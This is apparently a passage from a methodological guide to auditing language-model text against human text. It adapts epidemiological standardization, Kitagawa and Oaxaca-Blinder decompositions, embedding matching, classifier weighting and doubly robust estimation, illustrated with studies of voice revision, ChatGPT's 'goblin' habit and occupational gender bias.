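van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, examined wording more systematically. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories under three instructions: to improve the story, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it. All three models used fewer first-person pronouns and longer words, and changed 11 other measures of style in a shared direction. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them.

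These changes are measured from the original stories, without human revisions for comparison, so they don't show how much of the change a human editor would also have made. They do show that an auditor who tries only one wording can get the direction of the change right but its size wrong. Running several plausible prompt wordings and reporting the range of results costs little compared with collecting human text.

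It is also debatable whether a request for one example is a request for a random draw from what people might say. In the Provo task, each person gave one guess, and the variation came from asking 40 people. A model that receives the same request 40 times is in some ways more like one person answering 40 times with no memory of the earlier answers than like 40 people. That person might well give the same word every time. Asking for 40 options at once doesn't solve the problem, because the model is then likely to vary its answers, whereas people answering separately often choose the same word. This may be why ChatGPT's list was even further from the human distribution than its separate answers.

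The appropriate human variation to compare against depends on what the model replaces. If 40 customers would otherwise have gone to 40 different writers, the relevant reference is the variation between people, even though each customer asked for only one story. Variation between people matters less when each user wants the best answer. The auditor can also repeat the test with an instruction to draw an answer at random from those a stated group of people would give. A model that matches people only under this instruction can reproduce their variation but doesn't do so by default, so users won't see that variation unless they know to ask for it.

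## Standardizing for case mix

An auditor who chooses the prompts can give the model and the human writers the same ones. Often, though, the model's outputs are responses to past user requests, and the human text comes from somewhere else. The auditor then has to adjust for the difference in case mix. Epidemiologists do this by direct or indirect standardization.

### From deaths to words

Neison described both methods in his reply to Chadwick. Actuaries had already used forms of indirect standardization in the 18th century, but Keiding and Clayton found no evidence that Neison knew of their work. He apparently developed his versions of both methods in the four weeks between Chadwick's presentation on December 18, 1843, and his own reply on January 15.

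Direct standardization applies each district's death rate at every age to one shared age structure. Indirect standardization keeps each district's own age structure and compares its actual deaths with the number expected at standard rates. Neison used the indirect method in an 1851 study of heavy drinkers. The group had 357 deaths, compared with 110 expected at the general population's rates, a ratio of about 3.25.

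In an audit of a language model, registers can take the place of ages, words of text the place of people, and occurrences of a particular word the place of deaths. For each register i, let hᵢ be its share of the human text and mᵢ its share of the model's output. Let qᵢ be the human rate and pᵢ the model's rate. Then

crude ratio = Σ mᵢpᵢ / Σ hᵢqᵢ

direct ratio = Σ hᵢpᵢ / Σ hᵢqᵢ

indirect ratio = Σ mᵢpᵢ / Σ mᵢqᵢ.

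The crude ratio compares model and human text, each with its own mix of registers. The direct ratio uses the human mix for both, and the indirect ratio uses the model's mix for both. Each register's share of the mix is measured here in words, but an auditor who counts the outputs that contain a feature would measure it in outputs.

### An example with three registers

Suppose the auditor has these figures for one word.

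| Register | Share of human text | Share of model output | Human rate (per million) | Model rate (per million) | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 20% | 60% | 40 | 44 | 1.1 |
| News | 50% | 10% | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Technical prose | 30% | 30% | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Overall (crude) | | | 14.5 | 29.9 | 2.06 |

For the direct ratio, the auditor applies the model's rates to the human mix: 0.2 × 44 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 20.3. Dividing by the human rate of 14.5 gives 1.40.

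For the indirect ratio, the auditor applies the human rates to the model's mix, which gives 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 26.5. We would expect this rate if people had written the same mix of texts as the model. The model's actual rate is 29.9, so the indirect ratio is 29.9/26.5 = 1.13.

Both methods show that much of the apparent excess came from the case mix, but they give different estimates of what remains. Most of the model's overuse of the word is in news, which makes up half of the human text but only a tenth of the model's output. The direct ratio therefore gives the overuse in news much more weight than the indirect ratio does.

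Each result is a weighted average of the three ratios in the last column. A register's weight is proportional to its share of the text times its human rate. News has 34% of the weight in the direct ratio and 4% in the indirect one.

The auditor could also standardize to some other mix.

| Mix applied to both sides | Human rate | Model rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.5 | 20.3 | 1.40 |
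| Equal thirds | 18.3 | 23.0 | 1.25 |
| Average of the human and model mixes | 20.5 | 25.1 | 1.22 |
| Model output | 26.5 | 29.9 | 1.13 |

Statisticians have long argued about this choice. The International Statistical Institute discussed the best standard age distribution at several sessions in the 1890s. The choice would not matter if the model overused the word by the same factor in every register. Here the factors vary so much that any single figure leaves out something important, so the auditor should also publish the rates for each register.

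### Choosing between the two ratios

*Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (Susmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the two methods in terms of how patients would fare at a different hospital. Direct standardization estimates how everyone in a population would fare at one hospital. Indirect standardization compares how a hospital's own patients fared with how they would have fared elsewhere.

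In the example, the direct ratio means that the model would use the word 40% more often than people if it wrote the same mix of texts as they do. The indirect ratio means that its current users see the word 13% more often than they would if people had written those users' mix of texts. The indirect ratio suits a developer interested in the effect on current users, and the direct ratio suits a researcher who wants to know how the model would do as a general substitute for human writers. A newspaper considering the model needs only the ratio for news, which is 2.

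Sometimes the indirect ratio is the only one an auditor can calculate from the available data. It requires only the total count of the word in the model's output and the share of each register, so the developer doesn't have to release separate counts for each register. Statisticians used this method in 1905 to study England's falling birth rate. English birth records did not give mothers' ages, so the statisticians used Swedish birth rates for women of each age as the standard.

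The indirect ratio is also more stable when the model has written little in some register. If the auditor has a million words of output and 100,000 of them are news, the word's rate of 20 per million in news amounts to only two occurrences. A third would raise the direct ratio from 1.40 to 1.74 but the indirect ratio only from 1.13 to 1.17.

Direct standardization can fail completely if a register is missing. *Direct risk standardisation* illustrates this with two hospitals, using a standard population of 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly people. The first hospital's death rates per 100 admissions are 20 for children, 10 for adults and 20 for elderly people. The second hospital admits no children, and its rates for adults and elderly people are 20% higher, at 12 and 24. Multiplying each rate by its group's share of the standard population and adding the results gives 15 deaths per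 100 for the first hospital and 12 for the second. The worse hospital appears 20% better because the calculation treats its missing death rate for children as zero.

Scaling up the second hospital's weights to add to 1 gives it a rate of 16, which makes it look only 7% worse. Leaving children out of both hospitals' rates gives 13.3 and 16, which correctly shows a 20% difference but applies only to adults and the elderly.

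An auditor with access to a language model can ask it for news stories even if its users never do. Hospital inspectors don't have this remedy for differences in case mix, because they can't send children to a hospital to measure its death rate.

### Ranking several models

Indirect ratios are unsuitable for ranking models because each ratio is weighted by that model's own case mix. *Direct risk standardisation* gives another hospital example. The national death rate is 90% for high-risk patients and 10% for low-risk patients. Two hospitals perform identically, with rates of 80% and 20%, but 40% of hospital A's patients are high-risk, compared with 30% of hospital B's. Hospital A's overall death rate is 44% against an expected 42%, a ratio of 1.05. Hospital B's is 38% against an expected 34%, a ratio of 1.12. Hospital B looks worse only because it has fewer high-risk patients.

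The same can happen to a single language model in two products. Suppose the model from the three-register example also runs in a second product, whose users request the same mix of registers as the human corpus. It still uses the word 44, 20 and 5 times per million in the three registers, but its indirect ratio is 1.40 in the second product, compared with 1.13 in the first.

A hospital can get a worse indirect ratio than another even if its death rate is lower for some patients and no higher for the rest, as Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) prove in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* In the audit example, suppose the second product runs a different model, which uses the word 18 times per million in news, compared with the first model's 20, and matches the first model in the other registers. Its indirect ratio would be 1.33, which looks worse than the first model's 1.13,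 although its rate in news is closer to the human rate.

Roessler and colleagues quote Yule, who warned in 1934 that indirect standardization "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". HSCIC, which then published England's health statistics, similarly advised in *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) that a hospital trust can compare its result with the national baseline, but that nobody should use the results to rank trusts.

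The error is sometimes small. *Direct risk standardisation* proposes a method that groups patients by predicted risk and then standardizes directly. For 146 English hospitals, its results were very close to the indirect ratios. But these were all general hospitals, which probably have fairly similar patients. A coding assistant and a story-writing app receive requests that differ much more, so their indirect ratios could be far more misleading.

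In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2017) examine a US government website that published indirectly standardized death rates for heart attack patients. They recommend direct standardization because it averages every hospital's rates over the same patients.

They also found that the website's statistical model pulled small hospitals' death rates toward the national average, because each had too few patients for a reliable estimate. At the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, 28.3% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 19.8% of similar patients at the busiest fifth. The model predicted 23.1% and 21.6%, so most of the difference disappeared. An auditor who smooths the rates of small registers toward an overall average could hide a real distortion in the same way.

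### Dividing up the crude difference

Instead of adjusting a comparison, an auditor may want to know how much of the crude difference comes from the case mix. In 1955 the demographer Kitagawa published a way to divide a difference into a composition effect, due to different mixes, and a rate effect, due to different rates within strata:

Σ mᵢpᵢ − Σ hᵢqᵢ = Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)(pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(mᵢ + hᵢ)/2.

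The first sum, the composition effect, weights each difference in share by the average of the two rates. The second, the rate effect, weights each difference in rate by the average of the two shares. In the three-register example, the crude difference is 29.9 − 14.5 = 15.4 per million.

| Register | Composition effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.4 × 42 = 16.8 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 |
| News | −0.4 × 15 = −6.0 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |
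| Technical prose | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 4.6 |

About 70% of the difference comes from the mix of registers. News contributes almost two-thirds of the rate effect, so a developer can look for the problem there.

In the composition column, only the total of 10.8 has a clear meaning. The model wrote fiction in place of some news, and the word is more common in fiction, so the change raised the overall rate. The news row is still −6.0, which could be misread as meaning that writing less news lowered the rate.

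Kitagawa's method averages the results of two simpler calculations. The first uses the human rates and gives a composition effect of 26.5 − 14.5 = 12.0, which leaves a rate effect of 3.4. The second uses the model's rates and gives a composition effect of 29.9 − 20.3 = 9.6, which leaves a rate effect of 5.8.

Ratios can be split in a similar way. The crude ratio of 2.06 is the product of the indirect ratio (1.13) and 26.5/14.5 (1.83). The second factor is how much the different mix would raise the overall rate if the model wrote exactly like people in each register.

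### Using regression

Strata work well for categories such as register but not for quantities such as prompt length. In 1973 the economists Oaxaca and Blinder each published a version of the decomposition that uses regression. This version is now a standard way to study differences such as the gender pay gap.

Suppose the auditor fits one line to the human texts and another to the model's, each relating the rate of some feature to x, the length of the prompt in hundreds of words. The human rate is 5 + 2x and the model's is 8 + 3x. The human writers' prompts average 400 words and the model's average 600, so the average rates are 13 and 26.

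With the human line as the reference, the extra 200 words account for 2 × 2 = 4 of the difference of 13. Economists call this part "explained" and the other 9 "unexplained". With the model's line as the reference, the explained part is 2 × 3 = 6 and the unexplained part is 7.

In general, if α is a line's intercept, β its slope and x̄ the average of x, the decomposition with the human line as the reference is

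ȳ_M − ȳ_H = (x̄_M − x̄_H)β_H + [(α_M − α_H) + x̄_M(β_M − β_H)],

where M is the model, H is the human writers and ȳ is the average rate. The first term is the explained part. Replacing β_H with β_M in that term, and x̄_M with x̄_H in the brackets, makes the model the reference. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists a third common choice, the average of the two slopes.

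*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, notes that a regression with a separate indicator for every stratum gives nearly the same composition effect as Kitagawa's method. In the three-register example, such a regression gives an explained part of 12.0 with one reference, 9.6 with the other, and 10.8 with the average of the two, which is exactly Kitagawa's result.

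Calling a difference "explained" means only that it is associated with a difference in the measured factors, not that it is acceptable. Regression also assumes that the relationships are linear, so a curved relationship can cause part of the difference to be misclassified as explained or unexplained. Weighting the texts is an alternative when there are many factors.

### When the choice of reference reverses the conclusion

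In the examples so far, changing the reference changed the size of an effect but not its direction. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the direction can change too. They studied deaths among intensive care patients whose heart rates were moderately raised on admission. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women.

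| Reference | Explained by condition on admission | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Men | −0.7 points | +4.2 points |

With women as the reference, the men seem to have died more often partly because they arrived in worse condition, but the men seem to have arrived in slightly better condition when they are the reference. The result reverses because some measurements predicted a higher risk of death for women but a lower one for men.

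This is weaker than a clear contradiction, since −0.7 has a standard error of 1.1 and the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. Across 139 overlapping or separate selections of patients, at least one part changed sign in 27 with ordinary linear regression, but only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. A more flexible method didn't solve the problem. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

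More data wouldn't necessarily solve it either, as Quintero and colleagues prove. Boggia's rates for corrective phrases such as "not X, but Y" can illustrate this for language models. Claude used these phrases more often than people did in speeches (33.5 per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9) but less often in informal answers (1.3, compared with 8.2). Suppose that these rates are exact and that speeches make up 10% of the human text and 50% of Claude's output.

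| Mix applied to both sides | Human rate | Claude's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (10% speeches) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Claude's (50% speeches) | 11.6 | 17.4 | 1.51 |

Claude appears to use these phrases half as often as people when the results are weighted by the human mix, and one and a half times as often when they are weighted by its own mix. Both calculations are correct, but their average would not describe either register.

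Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results for both references. If the results point in opposite directions, an auditor should report the rates for each stratum instead of an overall verdict.

### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a real case in which a small part of a chatbot's traffic had a large effect on its vocabulary. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This comparison was not adjusted for case mix, so the rise could have reflected a change in what users asked for.

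ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, and OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in one called Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The ratio of its rate to the rate in all other responses was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78.

If the Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the same rate as the others, total mentions would have fallen to 33.3/97.5, or about 34%, of their former level. Moving the Nerdy users to other personalities could therefore have cut goblin mentions by about 66% with no change in the model, provided that responses to these users then mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate.

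OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and attributes the subsequent drop in goblins from GPT-5.4 Thinking to that decision. An auditor who compared the crude rates for February and April might have mistaken the drop for a fix to the model itself.

The earlier rise was different, because rates had increased within individual personalities, which a change in the personalities' popularity can't explain. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional. But these percentages don't show which personality added the most mentions. The default personality could have added more than Quirky if it had many more users or started from a higher rate.

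OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that receive high scores. To hold the case mix constant, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The scoring system for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets. During training, creature words also became more common in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. Training for one personality had therefore changed the others, so the strata were not independent.

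Retiring the Nerdy personality did not end the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy, so the loss of Nerdy traffic can't explain the rise. A shift toward another playful personality, such as Quirky, could still have contributed, and standardizing across the remaining personalities would test this. But OpenAI also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's training data, so a real change in the model is the more likely explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI discovered the cause.

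### Comparing versions on the same prompts

An auditor comparing two versions of a model can avoid much of this work by giving both the same prompts. In its study of AI writing, Graphite gave each model one fixed prompt for each of 9,974 topics and measured how much the overall distribution of words differed from that of human articles. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.064 for Claude Opus 5. The topics and instructions were identical, so a change in case mix can't explain the improvement.

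A fixed set of prompts can miss a habit that appears only in certain uses. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, describes a small test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Each model was asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the other three never did. The post presents this and similar tests as evidence against human feedback as the source of the habit. But none of the prompts used the Nerdy personality, and ten answers per model were too few to detect a rare word. Arena, a website where users compare models, had meanwhile reported a rise in creature words in its much more varied traffic.

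Random sampling from real traffic reduces the risk of missing a habit, but it still yields few prompts from small groups. A sample of 1,000 ChatGPT prompts would have included only about 25 from users of the Nerdy personality. An auditor could instead test 500 Nerdy prompts and 500 others, calculate a separate rate for each group, and combine the rates with weights of 2.5% and 97.5%. Using the same weights for every version of the model would keep a change in a personality's popularity from looking like a change in the model.

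## Matching and weighting when there are too many strata

The examples of standardization so far used three registers or a handful of chatbot personalities as strata. Real requests also differ in topic, length, tone and format. An auditor who records 20 yes-or-no properties of each prompt has more than a million possible strata, and nearly all of them will be empty.

Comparisons between hospitals can also involve too many strata. In *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights*, Keele, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) compared complications after surgery at 523 hospitals, using records that distinguish 44 operations and 31 other illnesses, as well as age, insurance and type of admission. They note that direct standardization has traditionally been limited to a few such characteristics. When texts have too many characteristics to tabulate, an auditor can match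 similar texts, weight some texts more heavily than others, or predict what people would have written.

### Finding similar texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, usually several hundred of them. Software produces it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

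cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An auditor can use it to match texts in four steps:

1. Embed each prompt the model received, and a title or short description of each human text.
2. For each prompt, select the human texts with the highest similarity. Set aside prompts that have no good match.
3. Check that the two sides now agree on length, date and register, and read some of the pairs.
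4. Compare the feature of interest in the model's outputs and the matched human texts.

The auditor should match on prompts, not outputs. If a model overuses "tapestry" and the auditor pairs the model's stories with the most similar human stories, the matched human stories will be more likely to mention tapestries, and the measured excess will shrink.

*Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, a 2023 paper on matching patients with the help of their medical notes, points out that researchers may revise their matches as often as they like, as long as they don't use the outcomes to do so. For an audit, this means repeating the first three steps until the matches look right, and only then counting words.

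The matches depend on the text representation and distance measure, and *Matching with Text Data* (2018) compares combinations of the two by how many matches they produce and how good the matches are. Cutoffs are hard to set. When Vo and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection of "random" choices, they considered embedding similarity unreliable near the cutoff, where it could merge different questions or miss identical ones, so they had a language model judge the borderline pairs.

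### The bias amplification paradox

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) shows how much matching can change a result. It tests whether the image generator Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data, LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. Earlier work suggested that models do this, which is puzzling because a model learns to fit its training data.

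For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with a random sample of 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Software classified the people in both sets as men or women. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

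A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

In the paper's example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generates. The amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 percentage points. Because of the absolute values, the formula also works for occupations with a female majority. But it would miss a change from 30% women to 70%, which scores 0, and the researchers left out occupations whose majority switched in this way.

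The average amplification was 12.57 points. But on average, 59.5% of captions stated a person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions also seemed to state gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of images of women had captions that stated gender, compared with 30% of images of men.

Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. Discarding the images whose captions state gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that drew 10% women from a gender-neutral prompt would match the remaining images, but would seem to amplify the imbalance in the full set by 10 points.

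Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that resembled the prompts more closely. They first excluded captions that stated gender, then used the 500 captions with embeddings most similar to each prompt, and then combined the two restrictions. The generated images stayed the same. The figures are in percentage points.

| Training captions used | Average of four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
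|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Without stated gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, without stated gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Choosing the nearest captions raised their average similarity to the prompts from 0.385 to 0.704. It also corrected for differences in meaning that a keyword search misses. The random captions for "president" included one about a president of basketball operations, while the model, given only the word, tended to draw a national leader. The nearest captions were mostly about national leaders too.

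Finally, the researchers removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions themselves as prompts, with ten images for each. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average makes the model look better than it should, because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the generated person matched the stated gender 98.41% of the time. Captions that didn't specify gender are a more demanding test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points.

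The paper's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated gender and 10% in the others. The model's 10% looks like an exaggeration of the imbalance when compared with the combined figure of 25%, but it equals the figure for images whose captions, like the prompt, don't state gender. This is a parallel more than a strict instance of the paradox, because the original prompts produced no images for the subgroup with stated gender. Removing captions that state gender makes sense when testing whether a model reproduces its training data, but an audit with another purpose might need to keep them.

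Some amplification remained unexplained after both adjustments. It still differed significantly from zero for the "portrait" prompt and a prompt for a person at work, but not for the "face" prompt or a prompt for a smiling person. The averages of 0.68 and 2.05 also remained significantly different from zero. Prompt wording had effects that the matching didn't capture. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

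Another possible source is CLIP, a separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. Its training data is not public, so the researchers couldn't measure its contribution. They also used CLIP to classify gender, so its mistakes could affect the results. The embeddings used for matching may also contain stereotypes, which could make the "nearest" captions favor one gender.

### Repeating the comparison for language models

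The percentages come from one old image generator, so auditors shouldn't expect the same ones from a language model. But the cause of the false amplification also applies to language models, because short, neutral test prompts differ from most of the text that mentions an occupation.

Text adds a complication because the words that state a person's gender are mixed with the words that reveal it, whereas a caption is separate from its image. An auditor could cut each training sentence just after the occupation, treat the first part as the prompt, and record the first gendered word in the rest. "The female engineer" states gender before the cut, while "The engineer said that she" reveals it afterward. The auditor could then have the model continue the same openings, which would correspond to using captions as prompts, although the model may have memorized some of the sentences.

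*How far can bias go?* makes the unmatched comparison for OLMo 7B and 220 occupations. Women's share was on average 25 percentage points away from one-half in the training text and 35 points away in the base model's output. By the formula that Seshadri and colleagues used, this is an amplification of about 10 points if the auditor excludes no occupations. The paper's prompts, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", were gender-neutral, while the training sentences could state gender. The paper also counted gendered words in training sentences that mentioned the occupation, but counted whole responses from the model and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Either mismatch could account for some of the 10 points.

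The paper measures amplification as the average of G − T, without absolute values, so increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose women's share rises from 80% to 90% for nurses and falls from 20% to 10% for engineers. The average change is 0 even though both occupations have become more unequal, while the formula with absolute values gives 10.

Later training can also move a model away from its data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compares four stages of OLMo 3 7B, using stories about workers in 15 occupations. After instruction tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's. After the final stage, they were 3.14 times the base model's, which would turn an even split into 76% women. But the instruction-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most occupations in it appeared mainly with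 men.

The paper concludes that these totals can't explain the shift. But few of the 2.1 million training examples are likely to resemble a request for a story about a worker, and those that do could have a different balance from the totals. Matching would test this. The base model also received a different prompt from the tuned versions, so the odds ratios compare outputs from unlike prompts.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, a November study of OLMo 2 and Pythia (another open model family), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjusted more carefully, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They measured how much more often stereotyped word pairs occur together in the training text than their opposites do, and correlated this with the models' preferences between pairs of sentences. The correlation was absent at the start of training but positive and significant by step 2,000.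 This is good evidence that models pick up such associations early, but it doesn't measure amplification, because a model that doubled every association in its data would still rank them in the same order.

Vo and colleagues searched for individual training examples that might explain OLMo 3's repeated answers. They looked for requests with the same keywords and a short response that contained the answer. They found a clear source for only a small fraction of the 1,590 prompts they checked. But a keyword search misses paraphrases, and an answer may come from many examples at once or from earlier training.

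When the training data is open, an auditor could select training text that resembles the prompts and then measure how much amplification remains, but none of these language-model studies does this.

### Weighting with a classifier

Nearest-neighbor matching discards every human text that isn't close to some prompt. Weighting keeps them all but counts some more than others. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often people would use a word if they wrote the mix of texts that the model's users request. The weight of a human text is then the density ratio

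w(x) = p_M(x) / p_H(x),

where x is a description of the prompt or task, p_M is how common it is on the model's side and p_H is how common it is on the human side.

In the earlier three-register example, fiction made up 20% of the human text and 60% of the model's output, so each human fiction text gets a weight of 3. News made up 50% of the human text and 10% of the output, so it gets a weight of 0.2. Technical prose made up 30% of both and gets a weight of 1. The weighted human rate is 0.2 × 3 × 40 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 × 5 = 26.5 per million, the same as the expected rate from indirect standardization.

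With many features, an auditor can't count how often each combination occurs, but can estimate the ratio with a classifier:

1. Pool the descriptions from both sides and label each one "human" or "model".
2. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a description came from the model's side.
3. Convert this probability into a weight, with a correction for the number of texts on each side:

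   w(x) = (n_H / n_M) × π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

4. Multiply each human text's rate by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the total weight.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 human texts and 600 of 1,000 model prompts are fiction. Then π for fiction is 600/2,600, or about 0.23, and π/(1 − π) is 0.3. Multiplying by 10,000/1,000 gives the correct weight of 3. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same formula and splits the data so that the classifier never assigns a weight to a text it trained on.

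The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder than guessing the right side most of the time. When π rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the ratio π/(1 − π) roughly doubles, from 49 to 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to such errors and can vary wildly when the two sides have little in common. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, gives the right ratio if both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Embeddings of real prompts may not meet this condition, so the auditor should check that the weighted human texts resemble the model's prompts in topic, length and register.

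Keele and colleagues search directly for weights instead of using a classifier. The weights bring each hospital's average patient characteristics close to those of the whole population, with a penalty for very uneven weights. In their simulations, weighting removed most of the bias. But when the characteristics barely predicted complications, weighting produced a larger total error than no adjustment, because uneven weights add noise. Auditors should therefore favor features likely to affect what they are counting.

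The effective sample size measures the cost of uneven weights:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of texts. If 90 texts have a weight of 0.1 and 10 have a weight of 9.1, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 829, so the effective sample size is 100²/829, or about 12. For a word that appears in half the texts, the margin of error is then about 28 percentage points instead of 10. The weights of 3, 0.2 and 1 in the three-register example vary much less, and give 1,000 human texts an effective sample size of about 472. These figures slightly overstate the precision, because the formula treats the weights as known when the auditor has estimated them.

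### When the two sides don't overlap

Matching and weighting both require overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt on one side also occurs on the other. If users ask for recipes and the human collection has none, no weight can make up for it. Overlap is sometimes needed in only one direction. To estimate what people would have written for the model's users, an auditor needs human text for every kind of request those users make. The human collection can also contain text that no user requests, such as legal judgments, because it gets a weight near zero.

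Recording more features makes it more plausible that the auditor has accounted for all the important differences, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Suppose a feature occurs in 40% of human texts and 60% of the model's prompts. Weighting the texts to correct for this difference reduces the effective sample size by 14%. With 20 independent features of this kind, the effective sample size of 10,000 texts falls to about 460.

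Groups can also appear not to overlap when they do. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulates data in which one hidden factor matters and both groups cover its full range. Adjusting for many imperfect signs of that factor still makes the groups look almost separate. In an audit, a classifier might separate users' requests from human titles perfectly because only the requests begin with "write me", even if both covered identical topics. The resulting weights would be useless.

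*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes a text representation that keeps the information needed for adjustment but discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. An audit can do a simple version of this by describing both the audited and reference samples with the same fields, such as topic, register and requested length, before computing embeddings.

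If the gap is real, the best remedy is to collect the missing human texts. If that isn't possible, the auditor can restrict the comparison to prompts that occur in both the human and model data, and report what share of the model's traffic they represent. A result that covers 70% of requests is useful if readers know that the rest were excluded.

Capping large weights is another option, but it changes the auditor's target mix. In the example of 100 texts, a cap of 3 raises the effective sample size only from 12 to 17, while reducing the ten heavily weighted texts' share of the total weight from 91% to 77%. Keele and colleagues recommend examining extreme weights and trying different caps, which they can do before looking at any outcomes because their weights depend only on the patients' characteristics.

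### Combining predictions with weights

An auditor can also train an outcome model on the human texts to predict from a prompt how often a person's text would contain the feature. The auditor then applies it to the language model's prompts and averages the predictions. This uses all the data, but any systematic error in the predictions directly biases the result.

A doubly robust estimate uses the weights to correct that error. Let f(x) be the prediction for prompt x and y the actual rate in a human text. The expected human rate for the model's prompts is

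(average of f(x) over the model's prompts) + (average of w(x) × [y − f(x)] over the human texts).

The estimate has two parts: the prediction, and the average prediction error on human texts, weighted so that those texts resemble the model's prompts. The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. The three-register example, where the correct answer is 26.5 per million, illustrates this.

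| | Correct weights | All weights equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model gives 40, 10 and 5 for the three registers | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Outcome model gives 14.5 for every text | 26.5 | 14.5 |

In the lower left cell, the outcome model ignores register and always predicts the overall human rate. Adding the weighted errors raises the estimate by 12.0, to the correct answer. When both the outcome model and the weights ignore register, the estimate is the crude human rate.

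Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested such estimates on ratings of AI answers. In one experiment, they used ratings of conversations on controversial topics to estimate the average rating of conversations in which users chose their own topics. They represented each exchange by an embedding reduced to 15 numbers. GPT-5 supplied the ratings, from 1 to 100, in place of people, so the researchers knew the true average.

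| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.30 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% |
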